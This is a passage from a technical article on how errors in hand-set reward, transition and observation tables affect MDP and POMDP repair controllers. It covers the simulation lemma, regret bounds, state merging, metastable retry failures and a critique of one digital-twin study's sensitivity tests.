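A designer needs the true probability to do these calculations. Without it, the best available guarantee is a limit on how much damage an error of a given size can do. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on how learning programs should explore. It can be derived in a few lines.

Fix a policy. Let V̂ be its value in the designer's model, with rewards R̂ and transition probabilities P̂, and let V be its value in the real system, with R and P. Each value satisfies its own Bellman equation:

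V̂ = R̂ + γP̂V̂

V = R + γPV

Here PV means the expected value of the next state. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and splitting the difference between the last terms, gives

V̂ − V = (R̂ − R) + γ(P̂ − P)V̂ + γP(V̂ − V)

The first term on the right is the error in the immediate reward. The second is the error in the expected value of the next state, measured with the designer's values. The third is the forecast error at the next state, discounted by one step.

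Now let ε_R be the largest reward error in any state, e the largest error in the expected value of the next state, and Δ the largest forecast error. The third term is at most γΔ, so Δ ≤ ε_R + γe + γΔ, and therefore

Δ ≤ (ε_R + γe) / (1 − γ)

The usual statement of the lemma goes one step further, to remove the values from the right-hand side. Let ε_P be the sum of the absolute errors in the worst row of transition probabilities. Half of ε_P is the amount of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. At worst, that probability belongs in the least valuable state and the model puts it in the most valuable one. If W is the difference between the largest and smallest reward, no two states can differ in value by more than W/(1 − γ). So e is at most (ε_P/2) × W/(1 − γ), and

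Δ ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_P × W / (2(1 − γ)²)

The effect of reward errors on the forecast grows in proportion to the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from this that reward errors are less severe. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 in every reward changes the forecast by at most 1, but misplacing 1% of the probability in every row of the transition matrix could change it by up to 99. These are worst cases, though. In the digital twin's choice between the two sensor repairs, a reward error of just over 0.1 reverses the decision, while the probability for sensor A has to be wrong by 0.16 to reverse it.

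The lemma also holds for policies that depend on history, such as "reset twice, then replace". *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves a version for these policies, covering both reward and transition errors.

### From a wrong forecast to a lost reward

So far, the lemma compares one policy in two models. Regret compares two policies in the real system. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the usual way to get from one to the other. Let A be the policy that is best in the real system and B the policy the designer chose. The regret is the sum of three differences:

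- the real value of A minus the designer's forecast for A
- the forecast for A minus the forecast for B
- the forecast for B minus the real value of B

The middle difference is never positive, because the designer chose the policy with the best forecast. The other two are forecast errors, each at most Δ, so the regret is at most 2Δ.

The doubling isn't necessary for the failed sensor repair. The best policy down-weights sensor B, and the designer's numbers for that repair are correct, so the forecast for that policy is correct. Only the forecast for the chosen policy is wrong, so the regret is at most Δ.

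The usual form of the lemma then gives a limit too large to be useful. The designer's row for a noisy sensor puts 0.598 of its probability on the wrong outcomes, and rewards run from −1 to 1. The limit is therefore about 11,800, although no two policies in this model can differ in value by more than 200.

Stopping one step earlier, at e, is much better. The designer thinks the repair moves the system to nominal with probability 0.6, and that move is worth 0.488, so e is 0.6 × 0.488 = 0.293. Multiplying e by γ/(1 − γ) = 99 gives 29. The actual regret is 12.0 from the fault and 1.1 from nominal.

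Even a bound of 29 is weak. The policy earns between 0.7 and 1 at every step, so its value must lie between 70 and 100. This already limits the fall to about 30 without the lemma.

### Why the limit is so far from the loss

The lemma allows for the largest error at every step, but the designer's model is wrong only when a sensor is noisy. Applying the equation for V̂ − V repeatedly shows that the exact forecast error is γe, or 0.290, times the expected discounted number of steps the real machine spends with a noisy sensor. The lemma sets that number to 100. The actual number is 42 when the machine starts with a noisy sensor and 3.8 when it starts healthy, so the forecast errors are 12.1 and 1.1.

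An error in a row of the table matters in proportion to how often the real system is in the state that row describes, and the system is in that state more often when the repair for it doesn't work. In the designer's model, sensors are noisy 0.17% of the time, but on the real machine they are noisy 6.1% of the time.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates these two sources of error. "Response error" occurs when a simulator gives the wrong reward for the system's actual state, and "state-displacement error" occurs when it predicts the wrong states. The failed sensor repair causes only state-displacement error. The rewards in the table are correct, but the controller receives the 0.7 far more often than planned.

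*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) bounds the loss from planning with an approximate model. Like e, the bound measures a transition error by how much it changes the expected value of the next state, not just by how much probability it moves, so confusing two equally valuable states counts as no error. A looser version of the bound uses how far the probability moves, which suits systems with continuous states such as a temperature. If the value changes gradually with temperature, a prediction that is two degrees off adds little to the loss, even if the predicted and true distributions don't overlap.

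They also cover the long-run average reward, for which the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears. One set of conditions requires that every action in every state has some minimum chance of leading to the same group of states. The digital twin meets this requirement because smoothing gave every transition at least a small probability. Given the one-step error, the average reward could then fall by up to about 0.29 per step. The actual fall is 0.018, which is 0.29 times 6.1%, the share of time that a sensor is noisy.

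### How bad it can get

Lobel and Parr found another reason why the usual lemma overshoots. Its derivation lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, without noticing that the total soon exceeds 100%. They instead track how much of the two models' probability still overlaps. If each row misplaces a share k, at least (1 − k)ᵗ of the probability still agrees after t steps. With correct rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

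Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − k))

For γ = 0.99 and k = 0.01, the limit is 49.7 instead of 99. The limit for the failed sensor repair, rescaled to the rewards the policy can earn (0.7 to 1), is 29.5, which is not useful.

Lobel and Parr give an example in which the error equals the value of this formula, so the formula can't be improved without more information about the system. The example has a good state, with a reward of 1 at every step, and a bad state with no reward. In the first model, the system never leaves the state it starts in. In the second, it moves from the good state to the bad one with probability k per step. With k = 0.01, the value of the good state falls from 100 to 50.3. This corresponds to a designer leaving out a 1% chance per step of a fault that can't be repaired. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes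 that better results must come from better ways of learning the model, since sharper analysis can add little.

Mastin and Jaillet (2012), in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, had already worked out the corresponding limit on regret. If rewards lie between 0 and R̄ and no row misplaces more than a share k of its probability, then

regret ≤ 2R̄γk / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − k)))

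This simplifies to exactly twice Lobel and Parr's limit. For a task with a fixed number of steps T and no discounting, the regret is at most k × R̄ × T(T + 1), so doubling the number of steps raises this bound about fourfold.

Mastin and Jaillet also built an example that reaches their limit for undiscounted tasks. One case has three steps, a maximum reward of 1 and k = 0.1. The decision-maker's only choice is between two paths at the start.

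On path A, each step has a 10% chance of a large reward, which ends the task and is worth 3, 2 or 1 depending on how early it comes. Steps without it give small rewards of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.11 in turn. Path B gives no reward. The estimated model wrongly assigns the 10% chances of a large reward to path B and only the small rewards to path A.

By these estimates, both paths are worth 0.561, so a tiny bonus for path B leads the decision-maker to choose it and end up with almost nothing. Path A was actually worth 1.122, which equals the limit for T = 3.

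For the example to apply to repairs, a designer would have to underestimate the value of the best repair and overestimate the value of its rival by the same amount. Mastin and Jaillet say that cases this bad are unlikely in practice, but a designer who judges repairs by how sophisticated they seem could make both errors at once.

### Small errors

The limits above assume the worst about an error. For a small error in a known place, a derivative is more useful. In *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019) studied how the best achievable value changes when the transition probabilities go from P to (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q is another set of probabilities and ε is small. They had transport planning in mind, where planners often leave out rare events for lack of data and want to know which omissions matter.

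A repair has the same form, since the digital twin's rows mix the baseline with a certain return to nominal in the proportions 1 − ρ and ρ. Kern and colleagues prove their result for a fixed number of steps, but the derivative for the digital twin is easy to find. For a small change in ρ, the value changes by

γ × G × (expected discounted number of steps in the fault)

per unit of ρ. For sensor A, starting from a noisy sensor, that is 0.99 × 0.488 × 1.80 = 0.87. If the true ρ is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the derivative predicts a fall of 0.09, and the actual fall is 0.10. If the true ρ is 0.3, it predicts 0.26 against an actual 0.50. For a repair that never works, it predicts 0.52, and the actual fall is 12.1.

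Calculating a sensitivity at the designer's guess means assuming that faults will last about as long as the designer expects, so the result can badly understate the risk. It still shows which entries to worry about first. Starting from the nominal state, the derivative is only 0.08, because noisy sensors are rare.

Kern and colleagues calculate one derivative for a policy that stays fixed and another for a policy that the designer re-optimises after the change. In the digital twin, the two derivatives agree at first, because a small change in ρ doesn't alter the best repair, but they differ once ρ falls below 0.444. The re-optimised policy then switches to sensor B and never falls below 99.24, while the fixed policy keeps getting worse.

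The best action changes abruptly at 0.444, but the best value doesn't, because the two repairs are equally good at that point. Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022), in *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*, prove something similar for controllers that account for risk as well as the average outcome. Under suitable conditions, a small change in the model changes the best value only slightly, but they prove only a weaker kind of continuity for the policy. A designer whose estimate falls just on the wrong side of a switching point therefore loses almost no value by using the wrong policy.

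A large gap between the values of the best action and the next best also protects the choice. According to *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a choice among a set of options is still correct, with zero regret, if the gap is more than twice the largest error in any option's estimated value. In the digital twin, the best response to changed dynamics leads by 0.91, so every score can be wrong by up to 0.45 without changing the choice. For a noisy sensor, the lead is 0.1, so the limit is only 0.05. Larger errors can also be harmless, since errors that affect both options equally don't change the choice.

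### When the controller can't see the fault

A wrong repair probability does extra damage in a POMDP, because the controller also uses it to estimate whether the repair has succeeded. Suppose the digital twin's controller starts with a 100% belief that a sensor is noisy, down-weights sensor A, and then receives the label "nominal" from the HMM. Noisy sensors get that label 79% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the repair worked. The controller's belief in a noisy sensor still drops to about 34%, because the repair probability in its table is 60%. After a second attempt and a second "nominal" label, it falls to 11%.

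If the repair never works, the sensor is almost certainly still noisy. With the correct repair probability of zero, the controller would have kept assigning that a probability above 98%. The overestimate leads it to stop repairing a fault it hasn't fixed. This is harder to spot than a useless repair repeated forever, because the log shows a couple of repairs and then no apparent problem.

In some systems, even a small error has serious consequences. *Performance trade-offs in cyber-physical control applications with multi-connectivity* (Donevski, Leyva Mayorga and colleagues, 2021) studies a wireless device that chooses at each step whether to send data over Wi-Fi, LTE or both. Each connection alternates between good and bad periods, and the device can observe only the connections it is using. Four missed messages in a row shut the system down. The discount factor is 0.99999, giving a planning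 horizon of about 100,000 steps.

With exact transition probabilities, the POMDP policy earned about 0.1% less than a policy that could see both connections. Donevski and colleagues then changed the probability that a good connection turns bad, and adjusted the probability of recovery so that each connection was bad for the same share of the time as before. An error of −2% raised the loss to about 0.4%. An error of +2% caused a high loss, which they attributed to the policy adapting to the wrong probabilities.

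A cruder policy, which assumes the long-run average for a switched-off connection instead of keeping a running belief about it, lost no more than 0.6% at any of the errors Donevski and colleagues tried. This is weak evidence for simple controllers, because they ran the test at only one setting for the cost of using a connection. The crude policy was the same at the three lowest settings, and they call its good performance at the tested one a coincidence. When using the connections had no cost, it was the only one of their four policies that wasn't optimal, even with exact probabilities.

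## Errors in the structure of the model

Some errors come from the choice of states and from what the model allows an action to do, so correcting the tables can't remove them. The digital-twin model has no entry for the chance that a repair breaks a healthy system, and no way to record that a repair has already failed twice.

### Repairs that do harm

Najafi and Mirzaei's model assumes that needless repairs do no harm. They list this as a limitation, since refitting a correct surrogate or recalibrating a healthy sensor could disrupt a real machine. They suggest giving each repair a small chance of moving a nominal system into a fault state, but they don't calculate the effect.

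The multi-criteria scoring method would be worst affected, because it takes the wrong action 63.7% of the time. The system is in a fault state only 18.8% of the time, so the method must be repairing a healthy system at least 44.9% of the time, which is 55% of the time the system is healthy.

The system leaves the nominal state with probability 0.003 per step. For it to be nominal 81.2% of the time, faults must last about 77 steps on average. If each step of needless repair had a 1% chance of causing a fault, with the three faults equally likely, the chance of leaving the nominal state would rise to about 0.0085 per step, and the share of time the system spends there would fall to 1/(1 + 0.0085 × 77), or 60%.

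| Chance of harm per needless step | Scoring method, time nominal | POMDP policy, time nominal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 94.0% |
| 0.1% | 79% | 93.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 93.5% |
| 2% | 48% | 92.9% |

Both columns assume the least needless repair consistent with the published figures. Without any intervention, the system is nominal 52.5% of the time, so once the chance of harm passes about 1.6%, the system would be nominal more often with the scoring method switched off. The MDP policy never repairs a healthy system, and under it the system stays nominal 99.5% of the time.

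In Najafi and Mirzaei's test of different discount factors, the scoring method kept the system nominal 93–94% of the time. A 1% chance of harm lowers a share of 93.5% to about 83%.

The effect also depends on whether the harm can happen at every step or only when a repair starts. The scoring method holds each choice for at least 25 steps. If only the start of a repair were risky, a 1% chance of harm would lower the time nominal by about one percentage point.

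Adding the harm that repairs can do to a healthy system to the planner's model would hardly change its decisions. A fault lowers the value by only 0.29 on average, so even a repair that always broke a healthy system would reduce future value by only that much, and the reward table already penalizes a needless repair by at least 1.1. This penalty deters needless repairs well enough, but the model's forecast of how often the system will be healthy is still wrong.

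### Several faults in one state

The "noisy sensor" state covers noise in sensor A, sensor B or both. Suppose only one sensor is noisy at a time, each is equally likely to be noisy, and down-weighting the noisy sensor works 60% of the time, while down-weighting the other never works. Down-weighting sensor A then has a repair probability of 0.3 on average, and a planner using that number would calculate an expected noisy period of 3.2 steps.

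If the controller always down-weights sensor A, half of the noisy periods last an average of 1.65 steps and the other half an average of 65. The overall average is 33 steps, ten times the forecast, even though 0.3 is the correct success rate for a first attempt.

Choosing a sensor by coin toss at each step would cut the average to 3.2 steps, and alternating between the sensors would cut it to 2.8. Neither method could beat the best fixed action in a true MDP, but both do here because the listed state omits something that affects what happens next. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example of the same problem, in which merging two states makes the transitions and rewards depend on earlier events.

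The wrong repair could also make things worse. If the controller cuts sensor A's weight from 60% to 20%, sensor B's weight rises from 40% to 80%, which doubles the noise that a faulty sensor B adds to the blended reading. If both sensors are noisy, filtering may be the only useful repair.

This merger would be easy to undo, because the digital twin calculates a separate residual for each sensor. The companion study's original scoring method also had a rule for identifying the dominant sensor, but the four-state model doesn't keep that information.

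### Four states or eight

In the companion study's model-selection test, eight states scored best, with seven close behind, and the four that Najafi and Mirzaei used scored worse. The test used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), −2 ln L + p ln n, where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, p is the number of parameters and n is the number of readings. A lower score is better. Going from four states to eight adds 96 parameters to Najafi and Mirzaei's HMM, so with 1,000 readings, eight states score better only if the first term falls by more than 663.

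Even if BIC selects eight states, the machine may not have eight faults. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) warns that BIC tends to add states to make up for structure that the model lacks. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) tested this with simulated data that violated the model's assumptions, for example by including outliers, and found that the results depended largely on how severely the data violated them.

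Najafi and Mirzaei treat readings within a state as independent, but the residuals rise and fall in smooth waves, so some of the eight states may just be parts of a wave. They also don't mention any injected faults in their description of the test.

BIC can also choose too few states. In simulations with eight true states, *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models* (2026) found that BIC chose 1.7 too few on average. A designer therefore has good reason to look for faults that the four states combine, but needs to know what each extra state means before choosing a repair for it.

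### What merging does to the policy

Adding states to a model doesn't always improve it, because each state needs its own transition probabilities. Pollack and Steimle (2024), in *The Implications of State Aggregation in Deteriorating Markov Decision Processes*, simulated a system with 100 levels of health and a single chance to intervene. The best policy was to intervene once health fell to level 24. They estimated the transition probabilities from a limited number of simulated histories, merged neighboring levels, and measured the regret of the resulting policies on the true system.

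| Model | Regret with fewer histories | Regret with more histories |
|---|---|---|
| 100 levels | 948 | 218 |
| 10 groups | 505 | 426 |
| 100 levels, threshold rule imposed | 285 | 88 |

Regret is measured in months of life lost per thousand systems. Never intervening would lose more than 25,000 months, so all of these policies are fairly good. Merging into 25 groups gave the lowest average regret in both cases when the planner could choose any policy.

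Extra data helped the 10-group model much less, because its group boundaries were in the wrong places. With only five groups, a policy can switch at level 20 or level 40 but not at 24. The model's policy switched at 20, so it intervened too late no matter how many histories were available.

In the third row of the table, the policy was required to intervene below some level and wait above it. Merging then lost its advantage, because the rule stopped a few badly estimated probabilities from producing an erratic policy. A repair designer may also be able to use knowledge to rule out implausible policies instead of merging faults.

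Merging states is most harmful when they need different actions. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) proves that the total regret can then keep growing in proportion to the number of runs. The paper also shows that a program learning which states to group together can get stuck with a coarse grouping if it judges each grouping by how well it predicts its own labels. A coarse grouping predicts coarse labels well, so the data it generates never provide evidence against it. A method that judged every grouping by the same measure of value avoided this problem.

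A merged fault could go unnoticed in a repair log in the same way. If the log records only "noisy sensor" and "down-weighted sensor A", it will contain some quick successes and some long failures, but not the reason they differ.

### Repairs that have already failed

A fixed repair probability means that a tenth attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Suppose 80% of the faults in the two-state machine are software faults, which a reset clears 60% of the time, and the other 20% are cracked circuit boards, which a reset never fixes. The first reset works with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

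If it fails, Bayes' rule gives the new chance of a software fault:

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.615

The next reset therefore works with probability 0.615 × 0.6 = 0.37. Each failure makes a cracked board more likely:

| Failed resets so far | Chance of a software fault | Chance the next reset works | Chance in a fixed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 62% | 37% | 48% |
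| 2 | 39% | 23% | 48% |
| 3 | 20% | 12% | 48% |

A planner that used 0.48 throughout would reset forever, because resetting is the better repair whenever it works more than about 34% of the time. It would forecast a value of 5.42 from the faulty state, but the actual value would be 2.83. Always replacing the part, which works 90% of the time for either cause, is worth 4.30. The best policy is to reset twice and then replace, which is worth 4.95.

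No value of ρ can produce that policy in a model with one faulty state. The designer can get it by splitting the faulty state into "no failed resets", "one failed reset" and "two or more", each with its own repair probability. A POMDP could also produce it by treating the cause as hidden and updating a belief about it after every attempt.

A repair that has failed once may be more likely to succeed on the second try. For example, re-identifying the plant uses recent data, and the second try has more data from after the change.

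### Repairs that take time

The digital-twin model assumes that repairs take effect at once, but refitting a surrogate requires a window of data. Suppose refitting takes one second, or 50 steps. In the baseline matrix, a system with changed dynamics has a 90.7% chance of staying in that state at each step, so the chance that it stays there for all 50 steps is 0.907^50, or less than 1%. The repair would usually finish after the system had moved into drift or some other state.

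Najafi and Mirzaei describe how to include delays with a semi-Markov decision process, in which each action has a random duration as well as a random result. If the whole reward arrives at the start of the action, the Bellman equation becomes:

V(s) = max over a of { R(a, s) + E[γ^τ V(s′)] }

Here τ is the number of steps the action takes, and E is the average over both the duration and the next state.

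A one-step delay can change which repair is best. In the original two-state machine, replacing the part was slightly better than resetting. If a replacement takes two steps instead of one, and the machine earns nothing during the second step, the value of replacing from the faulty state falls from 4.30 to 3.20. Resetting is worth 3.80, so it becomes the better choice.

### Ageing and wear

A fixed transition matrix also leaves out ageing. In the same machine, with one-step repairs, replacing is best when the chance of a breakdown is 10% per step, but resetting becomes best once that chance passes about 19%, because the machine no longer stays healthy long enough after a repair to justify the more expensive option. That calculation assumes a new part leaves the breakdown rate unchanged. If a new part made the machine younger, replacement would be worth more, but a model whose state doesn't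 include age can't represent that benefit.

Repair equipment can wear out too. If each use has a 1% chance of breaking the mechanism, 65 useless attempts have a 48% chance of breaking it.

*A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) includes this kind of wear in an MDP. In its example, a robot has wheels and tracks, either of which may break whenever the robot uses it. The wheels are faster on roads, and only they are fast enough to cross a bridge on the shortest route. A planner that ignores wear uses the wheels all the way. In one run the wheels broke just before the bridge, and the robot had to turn back and take a longer route. A planner that allows for wear switches to the tracks on the approach to the bridge to save the wheels for the crossing.

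To plan like this, the model must record which parts still work. With m parts, that multiplies the number of states by 2 to the power m, so the example's 36 locations become 144 states with two parts and 147,456 with twelve. Solving all the states together became impractical beyond six parts. Baldes and colleagues handled more parts by solving the cases with the fewest working parts first and reusing the results, which works because a broken part in their model never recovers. The model also assumes that the robot notices every breakage.

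### Wrong observation probabilities

A controller that can't observe the true state also depends on a table of how often each fault produces each label. Najafi and Mirzaei's HMM recognizes a noisy sensor only 21% of the time. A POMDP policy can compensate for a low detection rate if the table records it accurately, but it makes worse mistakes when the table is wrong.

The HMM labels a nominal system correctly 99.5% of the time. If the other 0.5% of labels are all false alarms that read "noisy sensor", and the controller starts out certain that the system is healthy, two such labels in a row raise its belief in a noisy sensor to about 64%. That is enough to justify a repair under the published rewards. If the real false-alarm rate is 5%, the correct belief is only about 2%, and pairs of false alarms are 100 times as common as the model predicts.

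The 21% figure is an average over ten fitted HMMs, and Najafi and Mirzaei note that individual fits can differ from it. The labels also come from the Viterbi algorithm, which processes a complete record and uses later readings to help label earlier ones. A live controller doesn't have those later readings, so its detection rate could differ.

The POMDP also treats each label as an independent chance to detect the fault. If the labels were independent, the chance of missing a noisy sensor 20 times in a row would be 0.79 to the power 20, or 0.9%. But the HMM tends to keep the same label for long stretches. In the extreme case, where the label never changes during a noisy period, it would miss 79% of noisy periods entirely, and waiting for more labels wouldn't help.

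Najafi and Mirzaei tested detection rates from 20% to 100%, but they recalculated the POMDP policy for each rate. Their test therefore measures the benefit of a better detector, not the loss from a policy calculated with the wrong detection rate.

Sensors can also get worse after the designer has measured them. *Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) models this by replacing a share λ of the readings with noise that does not depend on the state. This shrinks the difference between the readings expected under any two beliefs to 1 − λ times its original size. If half of the HMM's labels were replaced this way, the gap between how often noisy and healthy systems receive the "noisy sensor" label would fall from 20.5 percentage points to about 10.

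### How far the probabilities can shift

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating how wrong an observation table can be before a given policy loses too much value. The designer chooses an acceptable loss, and the method finds the largest shift, δ, for which the loss stays acceptable even if every observation probability moves by up to δ in the worst direction. The worst-case loss never decreases as δ grows, so the search can repeatedly halve the range of possible answers.

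| Task | Acceptable loss | Largest safe shift |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger (listen, then choose one of two doors) | 5% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Tiger | 25% | 1.5 points |
| RockSample (a robot looks for valuable rocks) | 5% | 14 points |
| RockSample | 25% | 71 points |
| Rover choosing between two routes | 20% | 20 points |

The percentages are hard to compare across tasks, because adding a constant to every reward changes what counts as a 5% loss. A limit in money or hours of downtime would be easier to interpret. The method also treats any observation with zero probability in the table as impossible, so it can't account for an alarm that the designer left out.

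Two policies that perform equally well under the assumed model can differ greatly in how much error in that model they tolerate. Suppose one inspector accepts a part after a single reading from a machine that misses 1% of bad parts. Another requires two independent passes on a cheaper machine that misses 10% each time, so it also lets through 1%. If each machine's miss rate rises by 5 percentage points, the first inspector lets through 6% of bad parts and the second lets through 2.25%.

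Kraske and colleagues found a similar difference between two inspection policies, one designed for a machine with 99% accuracy and the other for a machine with about 90% accuracy. Both started with about the same rate of bad parts accepted, but the policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerated much larger errors in the assumed accuracy.

### When automatic recovery makes a fault worse

The clearest documented cases come from large computer systems, where the automatic repair is often just to retry a failed request. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls retries an excellent response to temporary failures, but explains that in rare cases they create extra work that keeps the system from recovering. Engineers call this a metastable failure because the problem continues after its original cause is gone.

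*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a system that can handle 300 requests per second and normally receives 280. When a brief problem slows it down, users' programs stop waiting and send every request again, so the system receives 560 requests per second. Even after the original problem is gone, replies are still late, so the programs keep retrying.

The paper also cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft's Azure. Retries were the most common reason the failures continued, and contributed to more than half of them. The outages lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade were metastable. The paper attributes another outage, which lasted about 50 hours at Azure in 2025, to a network configuration change followed by waves of retries.

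These systems retried by simple rules, so they aren't evidence that MDP controllers have caused outages. But an MDP with a fixed ρ for "retry" would have the same flaw. Even if a designer measured that probability accurately under normal load, it would be wrong during an overload, when each retry lowers the chance that the next one works.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) traces the problem to scheduling that favors the harmful loop over the interactions that would stabilize the system. An MDP designer would need to include the load in the state and have each retry increase it. Waiting could then be the best action, since without retries the load would drop back to 280 requests per second, which the system can handle.

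## Testing whether a policy depends on its tables

A designer who doubts a hand-set table can test it in two ways. The re-solving test changes the table and solves the model again for a new best policy, which shows how the best achievable value varies. The fixed-policy test keeps the original policy, changes only the simulated system, and measures how well the policy does there. This second test shows how much a mismatch reduces performance, because a real controller doesn't get a new policy when one of its numbers turns out to be wrong.

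The results can be far apart, even for the two-state machine from the first section. The designer believes that a replacement works 90% of the time, so the policy is to replace the part. These are the values of a faulty machine if the true figure is lower:

| Replacement really works | Best policy after re-solving | Its value | Value of the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Replace | 4.30 | 4.30 |
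| 80% | Reset | 3.80 | 3.74 |
| 60% | Reset | 3.80 | 2.19 |
| 30% | Reset | 3.80 | −2.39 |
| Never | Reset | 3.80 | −20.00 |

Re-solving the model alone gives a worst possible loss of 0.50, which is correct only if someone changes the controller's policy to start resetting. Calculating the regret requires both tests, because it is the difference between the last two columns.

*Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability* (2026) compares a maintenance policy computed from estimated parameters with one computed from the true parameters, and finds a very small difference in cost. An algorithm produced those estimates by fitting the model to data, so the finding may not hold for guessed parameters.

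### What the digital-twin study varied

Najafi and Mirzaei ran five sweeps to see whether their results depended on the hand-set tables or on the discount factor:

| What they changed | Values tried |
|---|---|
| All repair probabilities, by a common factor | 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1 |
| The discount factor | 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 |
| All rewards, by a common factor | 0.5, 1 and 2 |
| Only the negative rewards, by a common factor | 0.5, 1 and 2 |
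| Every reward, by adding random noise | Standard deviation 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, with 20 tables each |

All five are re-solving tests, in which they solved the model again after each change and then simulated the new policies in the changed model. The best repair for each fault stayed the same, except for occasional switches at the highest noise level. They conclude that their findings are robust to variations in both hand-set tables.

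If re-solving doesn't change a policy, it gives the same result as keeping the policy fixed. So for the controller that observes the true state, the repair sweep measures the loss from overestimating all the repair probabilities by the same factor. It doesn't measure this loss for the POMDP controller, whose belief update also uses those probabilities. That controller used the reduced probabilities throughout the sweep, so the results leave out the loss from giving up on a repair too soon because the assumed probability is too high.

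### Why four of the sweeps could not change the policy

The formula for comparing two actions in the same state was:

score(a) − score(b) = [R(a, s) − R(b, s)] + γ × (ρ of a − ρ of b) × G

If action a has the highest reward in its column and no other action has a higher repair probability, neither bracket can be negative. No other action can then beat a, as long as the gain from repair, G, isn't negative either. In the digital twin, the chosen repair meets both conditions in every fault state. In the nominal state, only the rewards affect the choice.

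The remaining condition is that G is never negative, and this holds if nominal is the most valuable state, since no mixture of next states can then be worth more than nominal. A short argument shows that it is. Suppose a fault state were the most valuable. It earns at most 0.9 per step under this policy, and nothing that follows it could be worth more than it is, so its value could be at most 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. But every state is worth at least 0.7/(1 − 0.99) = 70, and a healthy system earns 1 per step and stays healthy with probability 0.997. Its value is therefore at least

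(1 + 0.99 × 0.003 × 70) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.997) = 93.1

which is more than 90, so no fault state can be the most valuable. The argument doesn't use the repair probabilities at all.

Multiplying all the repair probabilities by the same factor keeps them in the same order, so the policy can't change at any factor in the sweep, or even at zero. Najafi and Mirzaei say this is because the correct repair still moves more probability to nominal than any alternative does. That isn't quite right for a noisy sensor, because down-weighting sensor B moves just as much, and the reward table decides between the two.

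The discount factor only changes the weight of the second term in the formula, which is never negative. The shortcut with 90 and 93.1 fails at a discount factor of 0.999, but solving the model directly shows that nominal is still the most valuable state. Its lead over a noisy sensor changes little, from 0.465 at a discount factor of 0.90 to 0.495 at 0.999, because the faults are too short for discounting to matter much. Najafi and Mirzaei say they expected this result.

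**All rewards.** A common positive factor never changes the best policy of any MDP, as an earlier section proved.

Sweeping the penalties doesn't change the policy, because the chosen action has a positive reward in every state and the negative entries stay negative. The policy never incurs a penalty, so its value also stays at 99.91. Deleting all the penalties wouldn't change the policy either.

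The penalty sweep is more informative about the POMDP controller, which sometimes has to act without knowing the state. If we again assume that it will see the true state at the next step, then under the published table it should down-weight sensor A once the probability of a noisy sensor exceeds 42%. Halving the penalties raises this threshold to 46%, and doubling them lowers it to 38%. Larger penalties make the controller readier to act because they also increase the penalty for ignoring a noisy sensor.

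For the controller that observes the state, the two hand-set tables therefore determined these four results before anyone ran a simulation. A harder test would change the order of the entries by making the repair with the highest reward less reliable than another repair.

### Random noise in the rewards

In the noise sweep, Najafi and Mirzaei added a separate random number to each of the 24 rewards, so the order of the rewards could change. They drew each number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

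The closest choice is between the two sensor repairs, whose rewards differ by 0.1. If each reward has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in their difference has standard deviation σ√2. Sensor B's reward exceeds sensor A's when the noise favors B by more than 0.1. At σ = 0.10, that gap is 0.1/0.141 = 0.71 standard deviations, so B's reward is higher 24% of the time.

| σ | Chance that sensor B overtakes | Expected switches in 20 tables | Chance of no switch in 20 tables |
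|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 24% | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 36% | 7.2 | 0.01% |

Najafi and Mirzaei report that the policy was stable up to σ = 0.10 and switched occasionally at 0.20. The calculation gives about five switches in 20 at σ = 0.10, which doesn't match their report.

They may have counted the two sensor repairs as the same action. The policy could then only switch to filtering, which would almost never happen at σ = 0.10 and would happen in a few percent of tables at 0.20. This fits the reported pattern, but they also say the switches occurred where two actions had nearly tied rewards, which better describes the two sensor repairs. "Stable" may instead refer to the most common policy at each noise level. The published description doesn't show which explanation is correct. Under their repair table, switching between the two sensor repairs hardly matters in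 practice, since both work 60% of the time.

Counting policy changes can also miss a problem. At σ = 0.05, there is another 8% chance that the reward for re-identifying the plant, originally 0.9, exceeds the reward for a healthy step, originally 1.0. The table then rewards an attempted repair more than a working system, but the policy usually does not change.

### Changing one entry at a time

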